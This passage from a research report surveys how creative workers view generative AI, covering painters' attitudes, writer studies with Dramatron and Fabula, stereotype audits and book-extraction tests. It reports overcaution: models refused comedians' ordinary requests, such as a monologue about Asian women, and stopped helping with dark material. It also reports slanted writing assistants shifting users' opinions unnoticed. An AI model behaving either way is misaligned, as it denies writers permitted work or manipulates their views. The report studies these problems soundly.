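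A person's field only partly explains whether they use AI. Tsao and colleagues rate digital art as a high-adoption field, yet many of the artists who refuse AI in Jiang and colleagues' survey work digitally. Evidence about career stage is mixed. The review found enthusiasm among people starting out and scepticism among senior practitioners, but in Adobe's survey, professionals with one or two years' experience were the least excited. Of that group, 18% used AI daily, compared with 47% of those with six to nine years' experience. Some 18- to 24-year-olds told Adobe they wanted to learn by making their own mistakes.

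Tsao and colleagues also suggest that in the fields that resist AI, much professional creative work may be formulaic and some talk of authenticity may be a way of protecting the profession. They don't test this. Someone protecting a livelihood could also sincerely value human work, just as Adobe could sell AI and still accurately report that designers like it.

### Where they disagree about the facts

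People who refuse the tools, use them willingly or use them reluctantly disagree partly about facts and partly about what art is for, which no experiment can settle. In Gotham Ghostwriters' survey, 57% of the heaviest users and 3% of nonusers considered AI a positive force for the profession. Using the tools may have calmed people's fears, or those who started using them may have had few fears to begin with.

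Willing users rely on their own judgment to keep the tools' faults out of their work. A writer who notices a stereotype should be able to remove it, so it matters how often the tools produce stereotypes and how obvious they are. Copying is harder to catch, because an illustrator cannot recognise a copy of a picture they have never seen. Judgment does not address the complaint about training without permission, which many users share. Those users disagree with people who refuse the tools about whether only the developer is at fault or users are too.

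Even if Chowdhury chooses his 5% of suggestions well, he may end up with the same plot turns as other crime writers who asked AI similar questions. The novelist Stephen May fears losing the "friction" of a first draft, while the technical writer in Gotham Ghostwriters' survey is glad to get past the blank screen. They may be describing the same part of the work, but they disagree about whether a writer who skips it loses anything.

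Reluctant users often agree with refusers that the tools are reducing demand and pay for creative work. But Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that US job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. Horowitz is not much worried about replacement, because "We are better than AI." Being better protects a novelist only if readers can tell the difference and will pay for it.

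## Do the worries fade once the tools are used?

Gotham Ghostwriters' survey could not show whether using AI eases writers' worries or whether less worried writers are more likely to use it. If using it eases worries, many of the worries among writers who refuse to use it come from unfamiliarity and should fade with practice. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they start using the tools, and very few have done that with creative workers.

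### Seventeen painters over five years

One team that did recruited 17 Chinese digital painters through social media in 2021, as described in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*. Eleven were professionals and six were hobbyists. They needed at least a year's painting experience, some awareness of generative AI and a willingness to take part for five years. They did not need to use the tools, and in 2021 only one of them did. Each year the painters gave an interview and rated their agreement with 12 statements from 0 to 10. The average scores for three of the statements were:

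| Statement, shortened | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have a positive attitude to using generative AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Using AI may make artworks more alike and reduce individual style | below 7.40 | 7.40 | 5.13 | 2.57 | little change |
| The copyright and authorship of AI-generated works need clarifying | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

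At first, the painters liked the tools less as they got to know them. Between 2021 and 2022, their average score for understanding generative AI rose from 2.82 to 4.00, and their score for frequent use rose from 0.06 to 1.33. Over the same period, their attitude worsened and they worried more about homogenisation. One painter who had been curious in 2021 tried again in 2022 and decided that AI pictures "all look the same". If the worries came only from unfamiliarity, they should have started to ease that year.

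Over the next two years the painters changed their minds, but the tools had changed too, so someone who disliked the pictures of 2022 and liked those of 2024 may have been right both times. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2021 these painters mostly took "generative AI" to mean avatar apps, style filters and Photoshop's retouching features. Their agreement that AI could reproduce some aspects of artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024.

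Many painters also felt they had little choice. Colleagues posted AI drafts in group chats, and by 2024 clients were treating AI sketches as normal. One painter whose colleagues were already using AI said, "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice." People who have to work with a tool every day may come to like it or stop dwelling on what they dislike. The researchers had no comparison group of painters who did not use AI, so they cannot separate the effect of using it from the effects of better software, pressure and time.

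The rising score for copyright is also hard to interpret, because it measures agreement that the issue needs clarifying. A keen user who wants to own an AI-assisted picture would agree as readily as an illustrator who objects to AI training. Both concerns appear in the interviews. In 2022 one painter said that AI borrowing from her drawings without asking was "stealing my future opportunities". By 2023 and 2024, painters were also asking who owned the AI-assisted work they delivered to clients. The score does show that copyright did not come to seem less important over three years of growing use.

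### How much 17 painters can show

Meng, Chen and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, describes the same 17 painters, with the same ages and years of experience, and uses many of the same interviews without the scores, so it does not independently confirm the earlier paper. It does correct the number of participants in both 2024 and 2025 from 13 to 14, of whom 13 took part in all five years. Some quotations are worded differently in the two papers, so the quotations are best read as the painters' meaning and not their exact words.

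Dropouts cannot explain why worry about homogenisation fell. According to the first paper's participation table, only one painter who answered in 2022 was missing in 2024. Even if that painter had rated the worry 10, the 2024 average would have been about 3.1 instead of 2.57.

The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. The researchers used one statement for each topic, and some are ambiguous. They count agreement that using AI "does not necessarily make artists more competitive professionally" as a concern, but a painter could agree without being worried. Another statement is about whether the painter has a general view of AI's future, "either favorable or skeptical", so an enthusiast and an opponent could both answer 10.

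The average scores for perceived risks stayed fairly stable from 2024 to 2025, but in the 2025 interviews five of the 14 painters reported shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One who used to make a concept drawing a week was now making at least three a day for almost the same money. Six of the painters were tired of AI's polish, and one of them again complained that the pictures all looked the same. This complaint does not contradict the low homogenisation score, because people can believe that their own style is safe and still find everyone else's pictures monotonous.

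The researchers also found that professionals worried less than hobbyists about losing market demand, averaging about 2.5 compared with nearly 4 for hobbyists in 2025. But they compared only eight people and left out anyone whose professional status had changed. The participation table lists three painters who were professionals in 2021 but not in 2023. One had worked in game art at a large company and said in 2022 that the studio relied on things AI couldn't reach. By 2025 this painter had left and knew of people still in the industry who were getting offers of half the old salary. Leaving out such people will make professional painting look safer than it was.

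### Writing a script with Dramatron

The painters looked back on a year's work at a time, but two studies by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recorded what writers thought of a tool while using it. The first tested Dramatron, which generates a script in layers from a one-sentence premise. In 2022 Mirowski and colleagues paid 15 theatre and film professionals £100 an hour to write a script with it in sessions of about two hours. They chose people with experience of AI writing tools, so very few participants can have been opposed to AI on principle.

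Of the 13 participants who answered the questionnaire afterwards, 92% agreed that the system's responses had surprised them, 84% found it helpful and 77% enjoyed writing with it. But only 46% were proud of the result, and more than half did not feel that they owned the script.

The participants enjoyed using the tools but still noticed faults. One said, "I am less sexist than the computer." Two playwrights who worked together pointed out that both protagonists were men and all the supporting characters were women. Another said that the women were always upset and, unlike the men, didn't want anything. These writers were willing to use AI and found the bias by using it, so it is hard to blame their complaint on unfamiliarity.

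They disagreed about copying. One called plagiarising existing scripts a problem, while another thought reusing published work could be a homage when a company creates a play collectively. To avoid plagiarism, the team rewrote the instructions for generating titles after one session. The two playwrights said such a tool would free artists from writing formulaic scripts but also take away work.

A theatre company staged five of the scripts at the Edmonton fringe festival in August 2022. The director had edited the scripts, and the actors read the first half of a script aloud, having never seen it before, and improvised the rest. The reviewer who wrote that the show "proves that artificial intelligence can in fact write a hit Fringe play" therefore overstated the AI's contribution.

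### What writers found in Fabula

Google DeepMind's later tool, Fabula, shows a plan of the story beside the script. It divides the story into scenes and the scenes into beats, passages of a few lines in which something dramatically important happens. Writers can change the plan and have Google's language model Gemini rewrite the script, or change the script and let the software adjust the plan. The paper *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 one-hour design interviews, three-hour sessions with 25 writers and a limited release to more than 250 writers. The interviews and sessions involved 42 experts, one of whom took part in both.

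Many of the writers praised how the tool handled structure. One thought it "terrific" at breaking an idea into workable scenes, and said they would have welcomed a first draft that good from a human. Several would use it to get past a bad first draft or build a story's world, then stop using it and write the dialogue themselves. Others found its prose "generic" or "corny", and attempts to imitate Brecht and Pinter failed.

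The writing sessions produced many stereotypes. When writers gave no details about a character, the model tended to make the person white and middle class. One writer who deliberately used gender-neutral terms kept getting a white man in his forties. The model wrote female characters as timid, quiet or gentle, and it would not make one mother evil. A writer who wanted a sassy older woman like the Central Asian women she knew got a bland one. When she asked for a Muslim character, the model only changed the name to a generic Muslim one.

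The criticism of Western story structure came mainly from the design interviews, in which experts discussed how the tool worked. Its planning method draws on Western writing manuals, which stress cause and effect and characters' thoughts and feelings. A professor of literature contrasted this with the *Nāṭya Shāstra*, an ancient Indian treatise that approaches plot much more through emotion, and said that South Asian stories tend to emphasise events over characters' inner lives. Other experts warned that feminist and queer storytelling was missing too. The developers had expected some of this criticism, so they had avoided prescribing a plot shape and kept Western examples out of their instructions to the model. The experts still thought non-Western details would be superficial additions to a Western structure.

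Writers' most concrete complaints in the sessions were about losing control. One could not add a character without upsetting the rest of the plot. Another changed scene 3 so that a character was locked up, but the character was free in scene 6. The developers responded by adding buttons for locking parts of the plan and for adding or removing scenes, and a chat window for writers who missed having one. In follow-up sessions, writers praised the added flexibility. Part of this worry was therefore about a particular piece of software, and the developers could address it. They could do much less about the stereotypes, which they attribute largely to the underlying language model.

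The writers' questionnaire answers about ownership, pride and satisfaction were mixed. Some who had edited heavily felt the story was theirs, while others said the machine had written most of it. One wondered whether a story still belongs to its writer if a thousand other people have reached it the same way. Another called the tool "absolutely amazing" for anyone who wants to put out "mediocre, sloppy content without having to pay". Seeing what the tool could do sometimes made writers more worried about being replaced, because a tool that writes a passable draft is a more plausible competitor.

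Google DeepMind developed both tools, and its researchers recruited the participants, ran the sessions and analysed the transcripts. For Fabula, they recruited through personal contacts. They invited criticism and published a great deal of it. A company has little reason to invent complaints about its own product, so the accounts of stereotypes and lost control deserve more trust than the praise. The Fabula sessions fitted a presentation and the writers' own time with the tool into 90 minutes, so some of the complaints about its complicated screen might have disappeared after a week of use.

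### The Creativity Support Index

The Fabula team also gave the 25 writers a questionnaire called the Creativity Support Index, which measures how well people feel a tool supports their creative work. *Quantifying the Creativity Support of Digital Tools through the Creativity Support Index* (Cherry and Latulipe, 2014) sets out six factors: enjoyment, exploring ideas, expressiveness, immersion, collaboration with other people, and whether the results were worth the effort. Users rate two statements about each factor on a scale up to 10, so a factor can score up to 20. They then compare the factors in 15 pairs, choosing the one in each pair that matters more for the task. The number of times they choose a factor, from zero to five, becomes its weight. Multiplying each factor's score by its weight, adding the six results and dividing by three gives an index out of 100.

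Suppose a screenwriter gives the following answers:

| Factor | Score out of 20 | Times chosen | Score × times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | 16 | 5 | 80 |
| Expressiveness | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Results worth the effort | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Enjoyment | 18 | 2 | 36 |
| Immersion | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 200, so the index is about 67. The poor score for collaboration has no effect because this writer never chose it.

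Fabula's index was highest among novices and people who had worked in film, and lowest among theatre makers. These groups came from a sample of only 25, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. But film and television writers also rated Dramatron more highly than theatre writers did, and participants in that study offered a good explanation. Both tools plan a story from the top down. Screenwriters are used to starting from a short premise, whereas some playwrights discover what a play is about only after finishing it. Novices may value a ready-made structure because they don't yet have their own.

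Cherry and Latulipe modelled the index on NASA's Task Load Index, which measures how demanding a task is, and they note that a single score on NASA's index means little. Scores are more informative when similar people do the same task with different tools. In *Composable Prompting Workspaces for Creative Writing* (2025), for example, 18 people gave a visual writing workspace an average of 82 and a chat interface 62. In *Exploring Interactive Color Palettes for Abstraction-Driven Exploratory Image Colorization* (2024), a colouring tool scored 83 and Photoshop 64. In both studies, the researchers had built the higher-scoring tool themselves. The Fabula team compared groups of writers rather than tools, so its scores cannot show whether Fabula supports a novice better than ordinary Gemini or a notebook would.

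The questionnaire may also contain an error. In the Fabula paper, the question about pairs begins "When writing comedy material", which looks like a leftover from the same lead author's study of comedians, *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024). If the playwrights saw that wording, the weights may reflect what they think matters in comedy.

More importantly, none of the 12 statements mentions stereotypes, copying, permission or pay. A writer could give a tool a score of 100 and still believe that its developer stole her novels. Studies of creative software tend to have this gap. Cox, Djernæs and van Berkel (2025) reviewed 173 evaluations of such tools and found that 90% measured the user's experience, 54% measured the quality of the work and only 15% measured benefits to the user.

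### Why the surveys disagree so sharply

Jiang and colleagues' survey and Adobe's produced different results partly because they had different respondents and different questions, since someone can dislike a technology and still benefit from it.

Whom a survey reaches depends on who invites them, since a union, a software company and an illustrator with a large following each have different audiences. Among those invited, people with strong feelings about the announced subject are more likely to answer. Some results also leave out people who refuse to use AI, as Gotham Ghostwriters' productivity figures do. Fabula's 250 testers had all chosen to try an AI writing app, so it is unsurprising that many felt more inclined to write stories afterwards.

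In a hypothetical town of 100 illustrators, 60 refuse the tools and 40 use them. The refusers rate their worry at 9 out of 10 on average, and the users rate theirs at 4. This example assumes that whoever answers a survey is typical of their group.

| Survey | Refusers who answer | Users who answer | Average worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers | 60 | 40 | 7.0 |
| Announced as a survey about the harm AI does | 50 | 10 | 8.2 |
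| Sent out by a company that sells a tool | 10 | 30 | 5.3 |
| Open only to users | 0 | 40 | 4.0 |

All four surveys were conducted honestly, and nobody in the town has changed their mind. The average for all 100 illustrators is (60 × 9 + 40 × 4) ÷ 100, or 7. Without the 60 refusers, the average is 4.

Surveying only users can also make worries seem to fade over time. Suppose 20 of the 40 users have a worry score of 6 and the other 20 have a score of 2. A year later, the more worried half have given up the tools. A second survey of users finds an average of 2, down from 4, because it no longer counts the people who quit. Experience might seem to have calmed people, but the average for the whole town is still 7.

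The study of Chinese painters largely avoids this problem, because almost none of them had used AI when it began and few dropped out later. But the researchers describe the painters as self-selecting, and people who volunteer for five years of interviews about a new technology may be more curious about it than most.

### What experience with the tools can settle

Using the tools most clearly weakens the belief that their output is worthless. The painters who called AI pictures garbage in 2022 were saving some of them as references a year later, and professional playwrights found scenes they could work with. Using the tools can also weaken the fear of losing control, at least when developers listen to complaints.

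The painters' falling concern about homogenisation is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that they worried less, not whether their pictures became more alike. They may have worried less because the danger was small or because they had got used to it.

Using the tools confirms that stereotypes are a real problem. Writers willing to work with AI ran into them in both the Dramatron and Fabula sessions, and some had trouble removing them. The worry about pay also has some support, since several painters found that producing more did not earn them more. We can't tell from their accounts how common this is or how much of it AI caused.

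Experience with the tools can't settle other worries. An illustrator may work happily with an image generator for ten years without learning whether its developer had permission to train on other artists' pictures, or whether today's output copies one of them. She also can't tell from her own work how many commissions other illustrators have lost. Using the tools also doesn't change the value that Tracy Chevalier and others place on human-made work.

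A better study would start with a random sample from a full list of working writers or artists, including those who refuse to use the tools. Researchers would measure everyone's worries, then offer a randomly chosen half free access to a tool, with training and paid time to learn it. They would survey everyone for a few years, including people who declined the offer or stopped using the tool. They would then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, so that refusers stay in the average. Suppose that answers vary about as much as the painters' did in 2022, that half of those offered the tool take it up, and that using it changes their worry by one point out of 10. About 190 people in each group would then give the researchers an 80% chance of detecting the change. They should also collect finished work and income records to check whether what people feared is happening,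 since worry could fall even if it is.

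## Do the tools bring stereotypes into stories and pictures?

Writers who tried Dramatron and Fabula got timid women and white, middle-class characters they had not asked for. A few dozen writing sessions can't show how often this happens or what causes it, but tests with thousands of neutral prompts give a better idea. Because readers never see a stereotype that a writer deletes, experiments on what people do with biased suggestions matter just as much.

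### Why models produce stereotypes

One cause is the training data. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites research showing that children's books and fairy tales underrepresent female characters, and that male authors devote only a quarter to a third of their character description to women. A model that learns to predict such books learns the same imbalance. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which 77 language models completed openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have learned only to predict text, produced completions that favoured the speaker's group and disparaged outsiders. So did some of the models further trained to follow instructions. Since the bias appears before that further training, it very probably comes from the training text.

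Models also fill in whatever the user leaves open, and in doing so they can exaggerate a real imbalance as well as repeat it. Suppose that 80 of every 100 nurses in the training data are women. Choosing a nurse's gender in proportion to the data would give about 80 women in 100 stories, but always choosing the more common gender would give 100. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) analysed more than 1.5 million people in 41 occupations, invented by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. It found that the models came close to always choosing the more common gender, mostly giving each occupation a single dominant one. Their treatment of race varied, but it was always more concentrated than in US labour statistics.

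The third cause is safety tuning, the extra training and filtering that developers use to keep a model from producing offensive material. *We Don't Talk About That*, by Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, examined generated stories in Swedish and English and found that models often treated dominant identities as the default, while safety features could treat any discussion of identity as inappropriate. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in some stereotypically male fields, perhaps because tuning meant to avoid bias went too far.

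### Counting who appears, and in what role

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, collected 500,000 very short texts from five 2023 language models, including ChatGPT, Claude 2.0 and PaLM 2. They prompted the models for stories about Americans at school, at work or with friends and family, without mentioning race or gender. They inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and estimated race from first names, mostly using Florida voter records. About 75% of Sarahs in those records are white, for instance, so each Sarah counts as roughly three quarters of a white character.

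The team calculated a representation ratio by dividing a group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. In PaLM 2's stories about friends, couples and siblings, 84.1% of characters were counted as white, compared with 59.3% of the population. The ratio was 1.42, so white characters appeared 42% more often than they would have if the stories had matched the population. All other groups together made up 15.9% of the characters and 40.7% of the population, a ratio of 0.39. Across the five models, the lowest median ratio was 0.22, for characters with Middle Eastern or North African names in workplace stories.

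A headcount can look fair while the roles are not. Women were slightly overrepresented in these stories, with a ratio of 1.07, but when the prompt called for a powerful character and a dependent one at work, women more often got the dependent role. The pattern for some names was much starker. In the school stories, the five models together used four common names this often:

| Name | Neutral prompt | Star student or similar | Struggling student or similar | Struggling ÷ star |
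|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |

In one of Claude's stories, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her native language. Shieh and colleagues report some ratios above 1,000, but the largest depend on very few appearances in the powerful role. Juan's ratio would be half as large if he had been a star student 24 times instead of 12. Maria's counts are large enough to show the direction of the bias clearly.

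Whether a model looks biased can depend on the baseline. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that one could argue for equal numbers of men and women, or compare the output with some other reference. Baumler and Daumé's paper reports that 26.3% of American detectives were women in 2023. A model that made half its detectives women would be balanced by the first standard but would overrepresent women by 90% relative to the workforce. Neither standard is obviously right for fiction, and modern workforce data are little help for a story set in a medieval kingdom.

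Researchers have found similar problems in pictures. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of gender and skin-tone bias in the image generators Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, reviews earlier tests. In one from 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that prompts naming only an occupation or a trait produced images that amplified existing gender and racial disparities. Explicitly asking for a picture that broke the stereotype had limited effect, which should worry illustrators more than the stereotyped default images do. But image generators have changed a lot since 2023, so illustrators may now find them easier to direct.

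### Have newer models improved?

Newer models have not solved the problem, and it is unclear whether they have reduced it. *Generating the Modal Worker* tested models released up to 2025 and still found exaggerated majorities. Its results and those of Shieh and colleagues cannot show a trend, because it asked for profiles of workers and compared them with the workforce in each occupation, while Shieh and colleagues asked for stories and compared them with the whole population.

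*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that bigger models will be fairer without further work. In about 150,000 children's stories from five OpenAI and DeepSeek models, the larger models' stories matched psychologists' findings about human stereotypes more closely. The study also found that adding a stereotypically masculine or feminine trait to the prompt reduced gender bias compared with a neutral prompt. That fits the idea that models rely most on defaults when the prompt gives them little detail. It also suggests that writers who describe their characters in detail will see fewer stereotypes than appear in tests with neutral prompts.

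Repeating Shieh and colleagues' 100 prompts on each new model, with the same scoring, would show whether the ratios are moving towards 1. Researchers would also need to compare the roles characters are given, because a developer could correct the number of characters named Maria while the stories still showed all of them failing Spanish.

### What comedians could not get the models to write

*A Robot Walks into a Bar* describes workshops in 2023 with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Each spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then joined a group discussion. They gave the tools an average score of 54.6 out of 100 on the Creativity Support Index, which the researchers call mediocre. One comedian compared the output to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist".

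Many of their complaints were about what the models refused to write. One woman who wanted a monologue about Asian women received a statement about respect and inclusion instead. Another participant pointed out that the model had refused to write a monologue about an Asian woman but produced one from the perspective of a white man. A third could not use the terms "white supremacy" or "terrorist" and had to paraphrase them. A comedian who writes dark material said the model treated it as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping.

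When the models did adapt their output to other cultures, the changes were often shallow. One comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages and still got characters called Maria, Evan and Lexi. Another set a scene in Sweden and got names that weren't typically Swedish.

The contrast between the two monologues is anecdotal, because chatbots' answers vary from one attempt to the next and nobody repeated the requests to see how often each one failed. The researchers also expected complaints about stereotypes and censorship, and asked about both in the discussions. Still, the comedians were willing users, and they identified a problem that tests of representation can miss. A model that refuses to write about a group produces no stereotypes of it, so it would look better in a count of stereotypes.

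One comedian wanted less moderation, arguing that writers moderate themselves and won't use bad material. That is a good argument for letting professionals adjust the filters. They can cut offensive lines from a monologue themselves, but only if the filters allow the model to write it.

### Why queer and disabled writers object

Most of the queer and disabled fiction writers surveyed for *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) did not make the same complaints. In May 2024, 137 people who had been paid for prose fiction at least once answered the survey. Of the 54 who were both queer and disabled, 72% thought the effects of generative AI would be very negative, as did 52% of a comparison group of 75 other writers. The queer and disabled writers also earned less from writing, with a median of about $700 compared with $3,000.

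The team analysed written answers from 16 of the 54 and was surprised that they rarely mentioned biased output. The 16 objected to unlicensed training, to the threat to their already unstable incomes, and to writing without a person who means something by it. Only three had ever used the tools for writing or related tasks, and most had never looked at a tool's output, so how rarely they mentioned stereotypes is weak evidence about the tools.

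One of them feared that if publishers used AI to sort submissions, software trained on existing books might mark down authors who write "outside the box". The science fiction publisher Angry Robot had proposed using AI to sort an open call for manuscripts, then backed down within a week after protests. Writers could not avoid this bias by refusing to use the tools themselves, because the publisher would be the one using them.

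### Suggestions that make writing more Western

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested the subtler worry that one culture's style will become the default. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, plus an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose who got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

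The team used software that represents each essay's meaning as a list of numbers, then scores how similar two lists are, with 1 the highest possible score. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a small to medium effect. Most of the shift was towards the American style. AI brought Indians' essays closer to those Americans wrote without it by about twice as much as it brought Americans' essays closer to those Indians wrote without it (effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.12).

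A second test measured how well a simple program could tell which country a writer came from. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails, which mentioned no festivals or dishes that could reveal the country, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%, so the program could barely identify the country from emails written with AI.

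Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, the essays tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, details that are accurate but could describe many festivals. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

The effect on what people chose to write about was much weaker. Three of the 36 Indians with AI wrote about sushi and none of the 24 without it did, while the share choosing Christmas barely changed (13.9% with AI and 12.5% without). The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the similarity result because they treat 2,784 comparisons between essays written without AI as independent, although only 53 people wrote those essays. The participants were not professional writers and were paid $2 each. A novelist with an established voice might resist the suggestions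 better, or might accept them just as readily in a routine email.

### Can a slanted assistant change a writer's opinion?

A writing assistant can also favour one side of an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, those people were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards the assistant's view. The paragraphs alone would not show a change of mind, because participants in a hurry might accept whatever text appears.

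Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale and says it occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it made no meaningful difference.

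These experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, but the researchers slanted it on purpose, so the results don't show whether ordinary tools lean one way. *IssueBench* (2025) offers a way to measure that. It combines 3,916 kinds of writing request, taken from real conversations with chatbots, with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make almost 2.5 million prompts. The experiments also surveyed people soon after they finished writing, so the change in their opinions may not last. But even if a columnist who used a slanted assistant returned to their old opinion by the following week, the column would still express the new one.

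### Do writers correct the stereotypes?

Willing users often say that a professional can notice a stereotype and remove it. The comedians and Fabula's testers did notice many, but Baumler and Daumé's experiment casts some doubt on the claim that professionals can remove them. They had 414 people write 2,865 very short stories on their phones, most with a language model suggesting the next word. For each story, the researchers set the model to follow a stereotype or to go against it.

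Without suggestions, people wrote 6.4 male detectives for every female one. When the suggestions made the detective a man, the ratio was 10.3. This difference was not statistically significant, though only 74 people wrote without suggestions. Suggestions that made the detective a woman lowered the ratio to 1.4. For presidents, the ratio was 14.7 without suggestions, 34.3 with male suggestions and 2.4 with female ones. People were more likely to override suggestions that broke the stereotype than those that followed it. The researchers estimated that a model would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time for women to make up 26.3% of the detectives in the stories.

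Much of the stereotyping therefore came from the people, and their corrections tended to add to it. A third of them had limited or elementary English, and they weren't required to be writers, so professionals may do better. To find out, researchers could give novelists biased drafts, let them edit at their own pace, and count the stereotypes that remain. Even careful editors would have trouble noticing the imbalances that Shieh and colleagues measured, because a white hero is unremarkable in any one novel.

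There is only weak evidence on how much time and effort writers spend correcting the tools' suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues report that Indians changed suggestions in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, and they call the difference statistically significant. But they counted 100 resamplings of the same essays as new data, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Each accepted suggestion sped Indians up less than it did Americans, but Indians accepted more suggestions, and the total time saved was similar in both countries.

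Some artists have to do a lot of work to get around stereotypes in these tools, more than most illustrators with a deadline could manage. In *Dialogue with the Machine and Dialogue with the Art World*, Qadri, Mirowski and colleagues (2024) followed three artists with ties to the Persian Gulf region as they experimented with image generators for several weeks. One of them, dissatisfied with how existing collections represented Iranian women, built three models. One was trained on Instagram photos, another on vintage photographs from an archive of women's lives in Qajar-era Iran, and the third on traditional paintings. The artist then combined the models to create a single character.

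Developers could do that work themselves by collecting more material from underrepresented cultures, but not everyone wants them to. An art historian who took part in the project thought that "maybe it's OK for Iran to have these secrets", and one of the artists proposed archives that only certain people could use. One of the comedians blamed the models' unconvincing Black voices on a shortage of Black writers in the training data, but another wondered whether it would be cultural appropriation for a model to replicate a Black comedian's voice.

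## Do the tools reproduce existing works?

Generative AI tools can reproduce existing works, but how much they reproduce depends on the model, the work and what the user asks for. Researchers have extracted nearly whole novels from a few language models, but most of the models they tested reproduced almost nothing from most books. In ordinary use, generated fiction seems to contain few long copied passages, although very few researchers have checked.

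### What counts as copying

Research on memorisation measures copying that is exact or differs from the original by only a few words. It mostly leaves out close paraphrase, borrowed plots and ideas, and imitation of style.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get the text of *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1. The model wrote a scene with George R.R. Martin's characters in which a shadow "emerged from the trees". In the novel, a shadow emerges "from the dark of the wood". The team did not count this as extraction, though Martin might well call it copying. The squirrel that Midjourney drew in Chris Haughton's style would not count either, unless it closely matched an existing picture.

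### How researchers measure extraction

In the usual test for text, researchers give a model about 38 words from a book and check whether it continues with the next 38. Because models choose words partly at random, one failure is only weak evidence that a model can't reproduce the passage. If a model outputs the passage with probability q on one try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

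| Chance on one try (q) | Tries for an even chance of seeing the passage | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Researchers who have the model's weights can calculate q without all those tries. They multiply the probabilities the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). Long passages are better evidence than short ones because the product shrinks with each token. Even if a model gave every token in a 50-token passage a 90% probability, it would produce the whole passage only about 0.5% of the time.

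Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of generating it. That requires an average probability of about 87% per token, which is very unlikely for text the model has not memorised. As a check, they tested Llama models on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the models' training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely passage had a probability of roughly 1 in 10 quadrillion.

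Tests that count only exact matches miss copies with a changed word or comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 14% chance of continuing one passage exactly, and a 36% chance of producing either that exact text or one of two nearly identical versions.

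Companies don't usually reveal these probabilities for their chatbots, so Ahmed and colleagues compared the chatbots' output with the books. They found runs of identical words, joined runs separated by only a few words, and kept only the resulting passages with at least 100 matching words. This minimum avoids counting stock phrases as copying, but it also excludes a copied paragraph of 80 words.

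### Open-weight models: nearly all of some books, almost none of most

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, on 200 books from the unauthorised collection Books3. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

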